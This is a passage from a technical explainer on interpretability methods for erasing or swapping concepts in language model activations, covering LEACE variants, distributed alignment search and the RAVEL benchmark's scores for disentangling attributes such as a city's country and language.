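A researcher could instead remove only the first coordinate. That would leave the brand intact, but a linear classifier could then guess the company from the brand with 90 percent accuracy. He et al. prove that this conflict arises for any two correlated yes/no concepts. Linear erasure can hide the company either across all texts or among texts with the same brand label, but it cannot do both unless it also removes everything a linear classifier could use to read the brand.

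He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that hides the concept only among examples with the same label for the neighbour. They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays, where the concept to erase was a chest tube and the neighbour was a collapsed lung, which such tubes often treat. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. In one model's representations, LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lung from 0.91 to 0.73, while TC-LEACE lowered it only to 0.87. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was about equally detectable after either method, with an AUROC of 0.77, so LEACE damaged the diagnosis more without hiding the tube any better in that comparison.

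The choice of method matters less when the concepts are weakly correlated. Across 85 pairs of attributes in the celebrity photographs, TC-LEACE clearly helped only in the most correlated third, and its overall advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. He and colleagues could also predict most of LEACE's damage to linear classifiers from measurements made before the erasure. Their experiments used image models, but the proof applies to vectors in general, including a language model's activations.

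### Protecting a named neighbour

If a researcher knows which neighbour is at risk, they can add a term or a constraint that protects it. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, did this by further training of models such as BERT. They start from a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which, and use it to choose a treated concept to remove and a control concept to keep. In outline, training minimises

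L_text + L_control − λL_treated

where each L is a prediction loss and λ sets the strength of the removal. The minus sign rewards the model for making the treated concept hard to predict, while the control concept has to stay predictable. With the company as treated concept and the brand as control, a change in behaviour would be better evidence about the company. But the further training produces a different model. Elazar and colleagues avoided adversarial training for this reason, since they wanted to study the original model's behaviour.

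Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, leave the model unchanged and add a constraint to LEACE. Their method, SPLICE, erases z while preserving the covariance with a neighbour y:

P Cov(x, z) = 0 and P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

In the company and brand example, this means dividing B − 0.8A by 0.36. The average brand reading returns to 1, but texts about the brand alone now read 5. SPLICE has only rescaled what remained, without recovering any lost information. Holstege and colleagues prove that a new linear classifier trained without regularisation makes the same predictions after SPLICE as after LEACE. The scale matters when the later part of the model stays fixed, as when a researcher intervenes on a language model.

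Holstege and colleagues tested this on the last layer of three Llama models, with prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". The goal was to erase the gender stereotype of a profession while keeping its factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". For each concept, they measured how much a one-unit rise in its score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she", where 1 means no effect. In Llama 3 8B, the stereotype multiplier fell from 3.98 to 0.88 with LEACE and 0.82 with SPLICE. The factual multiplier fell from 19.0 to 7.7 with LEACE, but only to 13.4 with SPLICE. In Llama 2 7B, however, SPLICE raised the factual multiplier from 15.7 to 24.3, so the model's use of factual gender still changed. They also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers, where researchers most often intervene.

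Other methods try to find a better direction to remove. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) estimates the subspaces of both concepts together and then removes only one. This resembles regressing the activations on both labels, and it gives up the guarantee that no linear classifier can recover the erased concept.

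Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, push the concept directions apart. They worked with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. Beards and neckties often occur together in its pictures of men, and the usual estimation methods give them similar directions. Their training objective is

L = L_concept + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The rows of C are the concept directions, L_concept measures how well they fit the labelled activations, and the second term penalises any angle between them other than a right angle. After 300 rounds of training, the directions were almost perpendicular and on average still separated images with and without each attribute nearly as well as before. Separation improved for "pale skin" but got worse for "young".

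When Erogullari and colleagues added the original necktie direction to an image generator's representation, the people in the pictures also acquired moustaches and glasses. Adding the adjusted direction produced the necktie with much less of these side effects. To test removal, they trained a classifier for blond hair on pictures in which blond people often appeared with a printed timestamp, and the timestamp often appeared with a white box. Removing the original timestamp direction greatly reduced accuracy on pictures with neither artifact. Removing the adjusted direction avoided most of that damage and made the classifier more robust to timestamps.

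Forcing two estimated directions to be perpendicular is correct only if the model's own directions are perpendicular. They are in the company and brand example, and turning the two estimates apart by equal amounts until they are perpendicular recovers a and b exactly. For "animal" and "mammal", which share a component, the same procedure would give wrong directions. Rane and colleagues criticise forced orthogonality for treating one symptom of the deeper problem that standard methods analyse each concept without accounting for the others.

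All these methods protect only the neighbours that someone has labelled, so researchers have begun to check unlabelled ones after erasure. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) describes erasing 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and the Second World War, from a Gemma and a Llama model, and its overall score includes accuracy on questions from similar domains. For image generators, *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) distinguishes collateral forgetting, which is damage to nearby concepts, from indirect recovery, where related words such as "jockey" and "saddle" bring back an erased concept that the prompt doesn't name. Both failures occur in the company and brand example, where the brand signal weakens and the company remains recoverable.

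### Does a drop in performance show that the model used the concept?

In the original amnesic probing experiments, BERT predicted words with 94 percent accuracy when it could see them. After Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase coarse parts of speech, accuracy fell to 62 percent. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 90 percent, so the loss of dimensions alone did not explain the drop. A probe could identify the beginning of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, but erasing phrase boundaries did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. They concluded that BERT used parts of speech at that stage but not phrase boundaries, although probes could detect both.

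Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that a model's accuracy can drop after a concept is erased even if the model never used that concept. Suppose gender and profession are correlated in a set of biographies, and the model represents them in separate dimensions. They prove that a probe for gender may put weight on the profession dimension even when the gender dimension alone gives perfect accuracy. A standard training objective favours a wide margin between the two classes, and profession can widen the margin for the hardest examples. INLP then projects out a direction that includes some of the profession dimension, which mixes the two concepts.

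To test this, they trained classifiers on data in which the unwanted concept never varied, so using it could not improve accuracy. Erasing the concept should then have made no difference. On artificial sentences, INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, and did so faster when the concepts were more strongly correlated. The same happened to a classifier that detected contradictions between sentences when the unwanted concept, negation words such as "never", was correlated with contradiction. It kept its accuracy only when the two were uncorrelated. Amnesic probing would have wrongly indicated that these classifiers relied on the erased concept. Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem, because after some rounds the classifier for artificial sentences depended on the unwanted concept more than it had at the start.

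Kumar and colleagues found similar failures in adversarial training, the general approach behind CausaLM. It left much of the unwanted concept in place, and it could make a classifier start using the concept when it had previously ignored it. They did not test CausaLM's control task, which might have prevented some of these failures.

Defenders of amnesic probing accept the criticism of INLP and replace INLP with a more precise eraser, LEACE. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment with LEACE, the largest effect was in BERT's layer 11, rather than layer 6 as with INLP. They also erased parts of speech at every layer of larger models, which raised the prediction loss of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random directions had no effect. A cruder method that doesn't adjust for correlations between dimensions raised the loss to 3.24,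 which would have greatly exaggerated the importance of parts of speech.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) applied the original controls to all three methods. The table shows how accurately BERT predicted words after grammatical relations were erased. Its accuracy before erasure was 94.1 percent. The last column shows its accuracy after the researchers gave it the correct grammatical labels and retrained its final part.

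| Method | Concept erased | Random directions erased | Correct labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 4.7% | 87.1% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 93.7% | 96.6% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the concept, so the result was uninterpretable. Mean projection and LEACE passed both controls.

This addresses the complaint that INLP removes too many dimensions, but not the one about correlated concepts. Suppose, in the company and brand example, that a later layer reads only the brand coordinate and never uses the company. Erasing the company with LEACE lowers the layer's reading on texts about both from 1 to 0.2. Removing one random direction from a space of 768 dimensions would hardly change that reading, so the layer would pass the random-direction control and appear to use the company. Restoring the correct company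 labels might not reveal the mistake either, because a retrained layer could use them to reconstruct the brand.

Fitting the eraser on texts in which company and brand are uncorrelated would also help, because Cov(x, A) then equals a and LEACE leaves the brand coordinate unchanged. Kumar and colleagues recommend training on pairs of texts that differ only in the concept. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) observe that the surrounding text influences both the concept and everything else in the activation. They address the resulting correlation in the measurement, by evaluating a subspace as if the two parts varied independently.

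Setting a concept to a different value may be more reliable than erasing it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compares leading methods on completeness (how thoroughly they change the target concept) and selectivity (how little they change other concepts). Every method showed a tradeoff between the two, but interventions that set a new value were more complete and more reliable overall than those that erased the concept, even when the procedures were otherwise nearly identical.

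## How can an intervention be trained to change only one concept?

An interchange intervention replaces a city's country instead of erasing it. In the earlier swap from Tokyo into Paris, the projection P determined which part of the activation came from Tokyo. Researchers can train P by gradient descent. They run the model with the swap in place, compare its answer with the one a clean swap would give, and adjust P to make the clean swap's answer more likely. The language model's weights stay fixed, so training changes only which part of the activation is swapped.

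### Choosing neurons

Differential binary masking (DBM) chooses among the individual neurons of an activation. Each neuron i gets a trainable number m_i, which the sigmoid function σ turns into a weight between 0 and 1. In the version that Huang and colleagues use, the activation after the swap is

h_new = (1 − σ(m/T)) ∘ h_base + σ(m/T) ∘ h_source

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A neuron with weight 1 takes its Tokyo value, and a neuron with weight 0 keeps its Paris value. Gradient descent needs weights that can change gradually, so training begins with mixtures of the two and lowers the temperature T from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷. A neuron with m_i = 0.01 starts with a weight of 0.73 and ends with a weight of almost exactly 1. The loss is

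L_DBM = CE(answer after the swap, A_E′) + λ‖m‖₁

Here A_E′ is the source entity's value for the attribute A, such as Japan when the entity is Tokyo and the attribute is country. CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to that value. The second term is meant to keep the mask sparse, so that few neurons change.

DBM works poorly when a concept is spread over neurons that also carry other concepts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a small network that receives two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should answer "true" only if both are true. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" when their values add up to more than 1.8. The inputs (1, 1) produce 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88.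 The inputs (0, 1) produce −0.34 and 0.94.

Suppose a researcher thinks the first neuron holds the first input, and copies that neuron's value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run. The answer should become "true", but the sum is only 1.54, so it stays "false". If the researcher instead undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and rotates back, the neurons have values 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the answer is "true". The network represents its first input separately, but along a direction that involves both neurons.

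### Choosing a subspace

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, trains this rotation.

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k.
2. Run the model on a base and a source input, and record both activations at that site.
3. Rotate both activations with an orthogonal matrix Q. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
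4. Let the later layers finish the base run, and compute the loss L_cause = CE(answer after the swap, A_E′).
5. Adjust Q to reduce the loss, and repeat with other pairs.

An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and angles, and rotating back recovers the original activation exactly. For an activation with 4,096 dimensions, Q has 16.8 million entries. Huang and colleagues reduce the cost by training only the k directions to be swapped, as the rows of a matrix W:

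h_new = (I − WᵀW)h_base + WᵀW h_source, with WWᵀ = I

The condition on the right keeps the directions perpendicular and of length 1, and P is now WᵀW. With k = 128, W has about 524,000 entries. When k = 1, it is enough to train an unrestricted vector v and divide it by its length.

A single rotation can also separate several concepts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as dividing the rotated space into one subspace per concept, plus one for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour under study.

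### A swap when country and language overlap

Suppose a model reads a city's country from the dot product of the activation with a = (1, 0), and the city's language from the dot product with b = (0.6, 0.8). Positive readings stand for France and French, negative ones for Japan and Japanese. Paris has the activation (1.6, 0.8), so both readings are 1.6. Tokyo has (−1.6, −0.8), so both readings are −1.6.

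Swapping along a gives the activation (−1.6, 0.8). The country reading is now −1.6, the same as Tokyo's, but the language reading has fallen from 1.6 to −0.32. The model would answer "Japan" and also lean towards "Japanese".

To keep the language reading at 1.6, the swap has to move the activation at right angles to b, along (0.8, −0.6). Paris and Tokyo differ by 1.6 in that direction, so the swap moves the activation to (0.32, 1.76). The country reading falls only to 0.32, 40 percent of the way to Tokyo's, so the model still leans towards "France".

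If a and b were perpendicular, swapping along a would change the country completely and leave the language unchanged. When they overlap, no swap within this plane can do both. Adding (−3.2, 2.4) to the Paris activation would produce the desired readings of −1.6 and 1.6, but this is not a swap, because the new value comes from neither city. The resulting activation is twice as far from the origin as either city's activation, and the model might never produce it on a real input.

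A real activation has thousands of other dimensions, which can resolve the conflict. Paris and Tokyo are 3.6 apart in the plane above. If they also differed by at least 6.2 in dimensions that affect neither reading, swapping along a single direction could change the country fully and leave the language at 1.6. The swap would rely on an irrelevant difference between the cities to move the activation to the right place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) recounts a dispute over whether effects of this general kind reveal anything about the model.

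### Adding a loss for every concept that should stay put

L_cause rewards the model for answering "Japan" and ignores what happens to the language. Huang and colleagues therefore add questions about the other attributes. While training a feature F for country, they swap F from Tokyo into a prompt such as "People in Paris speak" and reward the answer "French". For another attribute A*, the loss is

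L_iso(A*) = CE(answer about A* after swapping F, A*_E)

where A*_E is the base entity's own value. The full loss is

L = L_cause + average of L_iso(A*) over all the other attributes

Multi-task DAS (MDAS) minimises this loss over subspaces, and multi-task DBM (MDBM) minimises it over masks. MDBM generally works better without the sparsity penalty, because the isolation terms already discourage swapping neurons unnecessarily.

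The two-dimensional example shows what the extra term does. Let c and l be the country and language readings after the swap, and suppose the model answers "Japan" with probability 1/(1 + eᶜ) and "French" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ). With only these two attributes, the full loss is

L = log(1 + eᶜ) + log(1 + e⁻ˡ)

| Direction swapped | Country reading | Language reading | Full loss |
|---|---|---|---|
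| (0.97, 0.23), which minimises L_cause | −1.79 | −1.07 | 1.52 |
| (1, 0), the country direction | −1.6 | −0.32 | 1.05 |
| (0.95, −0.32), which minimises the full loss | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| (0.8, −0.6), perpendicular to the language direction | 0.32 | 1.6 | 1.05 |

Training on country questions alone finds a direction tilted away from the country direction and towards the overall difference between Paris and Tokyo, because moving along that difference helps to change the country reading. This tilt worsens the damage to the language reading. Adding the isolation term tilts the direction the other way, until the swap gives both "Japan" and "French" a probability of 0.69. The swap would then score perfectly on a test that counts only which answer is more likely, even though it has halved both readings.

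The best swap also depends on how the loss terms are weighted. Cities have six attributes in RAVEL, so each of the five isolation terms has a weight of one fifth. If language has this weight in the example and the other four attributes are unaffected, the best swap moves to a country reading of −1.48 and a language reading of −0.08. "Japanese" is then slightly more likely than "French", even though the loss includes a term to prevent this. In Llama 2 7B, Huang and colleagues could not fully separate country from language even with MDAS.

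Perpendicular features are not evidence that the model reads the concepts along perpendicular directions. In the example, training a language feature with the same two-attribute loss gives (0.32, 0.95), which is perpendicular to the trained country feature, but the directions along which the model reads the two concepts have a cosine of 0.6.

Where one attribute entails another, as country entails continent, L_cause and L_iso can conflict even if the model reads the two along perpendicular directions.

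### The site and the number of dimensions

All these methods leave some choices to the researcher. Huang and colleagues intervene at the last token of the entity's name, where the model has probably gathered information about the entity. They train a separate feature at each of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers and report the best result. For the subspace methods, they also try 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions out of 4,096, and use examples held back from training to choose among them. A larger subspace generally changes the target attribute more often, but also disturbs other attributes more.

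Trying every possible number of dimensions would be too expensive. An activation with 1,024 dimensions would need 1,024 training runs, as Wu and colleagues point out, and testing only a few sizes may miss the right one. Their method, Boundless DAS, trains the size together with the rotation. It applies a soft mask, like the one in DBM, to the rotated coordinates. For a single concept occupying the first b coordinates, the weight of coordinate i is approximately

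σ((b − i)/β)

Coordinates well below the boundary b come from the source, and those well above it come from the base. Training adjusts b while lowering β to sharpen the boundary. At the end of training, each weight becomes either 0 or 1. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS still requires a manual search over the number of dimensions.

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of tokens by training a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the intervention. The hypernetwork takes a description, such as "the country of a city", and the language model's activations on the base and source texts. For the base "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris", it selects the tokens "nna" and "Paris", and the swap between them changes the answer to "France".

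The hypernetwork scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, and also the option of leaving a base token unchanged. During training these scores are soft weights, so a base token can receive a blend of several source tokens. During testing, each base token can take its value from at most one source token, and each source token can supply at most one base token. To prepare the network for this, training penalizes any source token that contributes too much in total across the base text. Without the penalty, the hypernetwork copied the end of the source entity's name into most of the base text. When the penalty was too strong, the hypernetwork blended all the source activations, which Sun and colleagues describe as closer to editing the model than to interpreting it.

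The hypernetwork also adapts the subspace to the concept. From its inputs it computes a vector v, which defines a reflection called a Householder transformation:

H = I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv)

Multiplying a learned set of perpendicular directions by H turns the whole set but keeps the directions perpendicular, so one vector per concept is enough to specify a new subspace. The vectors for latitude and longitude were very similar, so automation does not ensure that two linked concepts get clearly different subspaces.

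HyperDAS could also have reduced its loss without finding any concept. The desired answer comes from the source if the description matches the question in the base text, and from the base if it doesn't. The hypernetwork could therefore have compared the two, copied everything from the source when they matched, and done nothing otherwise. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the attribute named in the base text from the hypernetwork.

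HyperDAS did not always choose the tokens a researcher would. For three-token city names, it usually took information from the last token of the source name and inserted it at the second-to-last token of the base name. Sun and colleagues trained another version that had to treat the two texts alike, and it preferred the last token in both. The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of dimensions. HyperDAS also needs about 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS to train on the country attribute.

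### Matching a distribution instead of maximising one answer

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the probability of "Japan" rises, until that probability reaches 1. Suppose the model gives "Japan" a probability of 0.7 when the text is about Tokyo. Training will still favour a swap that raises the probability to 0.9, even though copying Tokyo's entire activation might not raise it that far. The two-dimensional example overshot in the same way, when training on country questions alone moved the country reading to −1.79, beyond Tokyo's −1.6.

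Bao and colleagues proposed a variant, CDAS, in 2026 that keeps the swap of DAS but changes the loss. As Tanyel and Ayvaz describe it, CDAS compares p, the model's probabilities for every possible next token after the swap, with q, its probabilities on the source text. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q)/2

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The loss is zero when p and q are identical, so a swap that makes "Japan" more likely than it is on the source text increases the loss. Bao and colleagues argued that maximising the probability of one answer makes interventions prone to overfitting. In tests by Tanyel and Ayvaz just before the output, changing the loss from cross-entropy to this divergence usually brought the effect of DAS much closer to that of copying the whole state.

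Matching the distribution limits how far the country changes, but it doesn't determine what else changes with it. In the example, two directions give a country reading of exactly −1.6. One is the country direction (1, 0), which moves the language reading to −0.32. The other is the overall difference between the cities, (0.89, 0.45), which moves the language reading to −1.6. On country questions, CDAS has a loss of zero for both directions, so the loss doesn't favor the one that changes the language less.

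### Which training examples separate country from language

Training a probe for country requires only the country of each city. Interchange training requires pairs of texts and the answer the model should give after the swap. The multi-task methods also require questions and answers for every attribute they protect, so they don't protect a concept that has no questions. CDAS can take its target from the source run instead of a written answer, but then the source text must contain the same question as the base text. "Tokyo is a large city" would not work as the source text because its next token has nothing to do with countries.

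The expected answers determine which concept training looks for. The table gives them for two possible features, with Paris in the base text.

| Question about Paris | Source city | Answer for a country feature | Answer for a language feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is it in? | Tokyo | Japan | France |
| What do people speak? | Tokyo | French | Japanese |
| Which country is it in? | Montreal | Canada | France |
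| What do people speak? | Montreal | French | French |

A training set with only the first question and Tokyo as the source cannot distinguish a feature for country from one that carries both country and language, because both lead to "Japan". Adding the second question distinguishes them, because the combined feature would produce "Japanese".

Montreal is useful because it shares a language with Paris, so less of the difference between their activations is due to language. But we can't use the last row to tell whether a feature also carries language, because even patching the whole state would leave the answer as "French". If the set contained only Paris and Montreal, whole-state patching would pass every test. Testing isolation therefore requires a source with a different value for the concept that should not change.

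Wu and colleagues used expected answers to compare explanations of how Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, decides whether a price lies between two bounds. Suppose the base asks about $3.50 with bounds of $1.30 and $8.55, and the source asks about $1.00 with bounds of $2.00 and $6.00. If the model represents whether the price is above the lower bound, swapping in the source's value should change the answer from yes to no, because $1.00 is below $2.00. If it represents the midpoint between the bounds, swapping in the source's value should leave the answer as yes, because $3.50 is close enough to the source's midpoint of $4.00.

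The same two texts therefore give different training labels for the two explanations. Features trained for the lower-bound explanation produced the expected answer about as often as Alpaca solved the task, which was 85 percent of the time. Features trained for the midpoint explanation did so at most about 72 percent of the time. The two explanations predict the same answer to every ordinary question, but they can be compared because they predict different answers for some swaps.

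Changing the source texts can also change the task. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) consider sentences in which John gives something to Mary, and the model has to name the recipient. If the source text replaces a name with a random one, the experiment measures whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, rather than whether it can produce the right name. Their benchmark therefore fixes the source text for each base text, so that researchers test every method on the same pairs.

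Even carefully built pairs can differ in more than one way. In some standard pairs for studying grammatical number, the subject changes from "senators" to "minister", which alters both the number and the noun. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs to change only the number, and made a second set that changed only the noun. Changing only the noun had no effect on average, so the extra noun change had not made the original pairs misleading. But the rebuilt pairs cannot separate grammatical number from other properties of the plural form, such as its ending.

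A trained feature can also pass every swap and still be a combination of simpler ones. Geiger and colleagues trained DAS on a BERT model that judges whether one sentence entails another, as "a man is in a taxi" entails "a man is in a car". They found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a representation of whether the first word entails the second. They then trained a second rotation inside that subspace, which split it almost completely into one part for each word's identity. The subspace held "taxi" and "car", and later layers could work out the entailment from those. In the same check on a small network that compares pairs of objects, the subspace for "these two are equal" did not split into the identities of the objects.

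## How does the RAVEL benchmark test whether a method found the right concept?

To compare methods for separating linked concepts, researchers need many entities, several attributes for each, and questions the model can already answer. Huang and colleagues built RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) in 2024 to provide these. Each method must identify one feature per attribute. The method's score depends on how the model's answers change when a researcher replaces that feature's value for one entity with its value for another.

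### Entities, attributes and prompts

RAVEL covers five types of entity, with 23 attributes in all.

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | Continent, country, language, time zone, latitude, longitude |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | Gender, year of birth, country of birth, prize field, prize year |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | Past tense, singular form, pronunciation, definition |
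| Physical object | 563 | 60 | Size, colour, texture, biological category |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | Industry, work location, duty, gender bias |

Every entity has a value for every attribute of its type. In the sample record in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for RAVEL*, Seattle has the continent North America, the country United States, the language English, the latitude 48, the longitude −122 and the time zone "America/Los_Angeles". Some attributes have few possible values, such as continent for cities (6) and texture for physical objects (2), whereas each of the 986 verbs has its own past tense.

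RAVEL uses two kinds of prompts. An attribute prompt names an entity and stops where the value of one attribute should come, either in a sentence such as "Paris is in the continent of" or in an unfinished data record. Some begin with a few solved examples about other entities. An entity prompt is a sentence from Wikipedia that mentions the entity but leaves no attribute to fill in. The source text can be either kind, but the base text is always an attribute prompt because the test needs an answer to compare.

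If the model doesn't know a town's time zone, a failed swap on that question is uninformative. Huang and colleagues therefore kept only the entities and templates on which the model is most accurate. For Llama 2 7B, this left 2,800 entities, including 800 cities, and the model answered between 94 and 97 percent of the remaining prompts correctly, depending on the entity type. They accepted a latitude or longitude within 2 degrees of the true value and checked open-ended answers, such as verb definitions, by hand. Because of the filter, the results cover only entities that the model knows well.

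RAVEL tests generalisation in two ways. The Entity setting uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for choosing hyperparameters such as feature size, and a quarter for the final test, with the same templates throughout. The Context setting splits the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same.

Linear probes generalise much better to unseen templates than to unseen entities. Huang and colleagues trained probes on layer 7 of Llama 2 7B, and nearly all of them had perfect accuracy on unseen templates. On unseen entities, accuracy was 96 percent for a city's continent, 78 percent for its country, 18 percent for its latitude and 0 percent for a verb's past tense. A probe trained on sentences about Paris can recognise Paris in a new sentence and output its latitude without having found anything that represents latitude in general. The zero for past tense was unavoidable,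 because a classifier can choose only among answers it saw in training, and no two verbs share a past tense. An interchange intervention doesn't have this limit, because the new value comes from the source text.

### The three scores

Suppose a method proposes a feature F for attribute A. Let E be the base entity, E′ the source entity, and A_E the value of A for E. The Cause score covers base prompts that ask about A:

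Cause(A) = average of [answer about A after swapping F = A_E′]

The bracket equals 1 if the model gives the source's value and 0 otherwise. The Isolation score covers base prompts about each of the other attributes A*:

Iso(A) = average over all A* ≠ A of the average of [answer about A* after swapping F = A*_E]

Here the bracket equals 1 if the model still gives the base entity's value. The Disentangle score combines the two:

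Disentangle(A) = ½ [Cause(A) + Iso(A)]

The score for an entity type is the average over its attributes, and the overall score is the average over the five types.

As an example, take a feature for country. A researcher swaps it from Tokyo into Paris, then from Paris into Tokyo, and asks all six questions each time. Suppose the model gives these answers:

| Question | Paris with Tokyo's feature | Points | Tokyo with Paris's feature | Points |
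|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan | 1 | Japan | 0 |
| Continent | Europe | 1 | Asia | 1 |
| Language | Japanese | 0 | Japanese | 1 |
| Latitude | 49 | 1 | 36 | 1 |
| Longitude | 2 | 1 | 140 | 1 |
| Time zone | Asia/Tokyo | 0 | Asia/Tokyo | 1 |

Swapping Tokyo's feature into Paris changed the country, for a Cause score of 1. It also changed the language and the time zone, so Isolation is 3/5, or 0.6. Swapping in the other direction changed nothing, so Cause is 0 and Isolation is 1. Averaged over both swaps, Cause is 0.5, Isolation is 0.8 and Disentangle is 0.65.

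The Isolation score would be the same if the language of Paris had become "German" instead of "Japanese". A low score can therefore mean that the feature carries other attributes of the source, or only that the swap disrupted the model's computation.

The useful part of the scale starts at about 50 percent, because two interventions that don't separate attributes at all can average that much. If the two entities differ in every attribute, an ideal full swap turns every answer about Paris into the answer for Tokyo, so it scores 1 on Cause and 0 on Isolation. Doing nothing scores 0 on Cause and 1 on Isolation. On the Llama 2 data, doing nothing would average slightly less, about 48 percent, because the model gets roughly 5 percent of the prompts wrong without any intervention.

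### Results on Llama 2 7B

Huang and colleagues published the following Disentangle scores in 2024 for a model released in 2023. Models and methods have changed since then, so the scores are a starting point for comparison. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most.

| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-state replacement | 40.5 | 39.5 |
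| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Relaxed linear adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task DBM | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Whole-state replacement fell well short of the ideal full swap. It makes the same change whichever attribute is the target, so its Cause and Isolation scores together give the share of answers that match either the source or the base. On unseen entities that share was at most 81 percent, so at least 19 percent of answers matched neither. One likely reason is that the swap replaces the activation at only the last token of a name, while the earlier tokens still belong to the base entity.

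The sparse autoencoder and the adversarial probe scored about the same as doing nothing. Most of the methods that train on swaps did better. Multi-task DAS did best, but its score of 65.6 is less than a third of the way from 50 to 100.

The separate scores show where the gain came from. These are the results for unseen cities, in percent:

| Attribute | DAS: Cause | DAS: Isolation | Multi-task DAS: Cause | Multi-task DAS: Isolation |
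|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
| Time zone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

Training on questions about the other attributes raised Isolation and lowered Cause for all six attributes. In one extreme case, for language on unseen contexts, the multi-task feature left the other attributes unchanged 90.3 percent of the time but changed the language only 20 percent of the time. Its Disentangle score was still higher than that of ordinary DAS (55.2 versus 40.9), which changed the language 54 percent of the time. Both methods may be too unreliable for someone who needs to control a city's language.

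Huang and colleagues also measured which attributes changed together. With ordinary DAS, swapping the feature for any city attribute tended to change the continent and the time zone too. For example, swapping the continent feature changed the time zone 62 percent of the time, partly because most time-zone names begin with a continent, as in "Europe/Paris". Multi-task DAS removed most of these side effects.

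None of the five supervised methods (the adversarial probe and two versions each of DBM and DAS) separated country from language, or latitude from longitude. Language and continent did separate, even though a city's language is a good clue to its continent.

An average Isolation score can hide a failure to separate one pair of concepts, such as country and language. Suppose a country feature always changes both the country and the language but never affects the other four attributes. Its Isolation score is 80 percent and its Disentangle score is 90 percent, although it does not separate country from language at all, and those are the two concepts that are hardest to tell apart. A researcher interested in a particular pair therefore needs the score for that pair.

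How well the attributes separated also depended on the layer. In the earliest layers, multi-task DAS found country features that failed on unseen cities. From layer 8 the swap changed the country fairly reliably, and between layers 8 and 16 Isolation rose from 0.5 to 0.8. The Disentangle score peaked at layer 16. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model gradually separates the attributes as it processes a city's name. This could happen if the model computes the language partly from the country in those layers. Swapping the country at layer 8 would then change the language too, but by layer 16 the model would already have computed the language.

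### Should a city's continent change with its country?

To score well on RAVEL, a method must change a city's country without changing its continent or language. Later tests kept this rule. *SAEBench* (2025) checks whether an intervention can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) tests only country and continent, using the 40 cities for which the model gives both correctly.

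*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) sets almost the opposite requirement for knowledge editing, which means changing a fact in a model, usually by altering its weights. If an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, the model's answers about which country the Colosseum is in and which language people speak in Rome should change too. The paper calls these consequences ripple effects.

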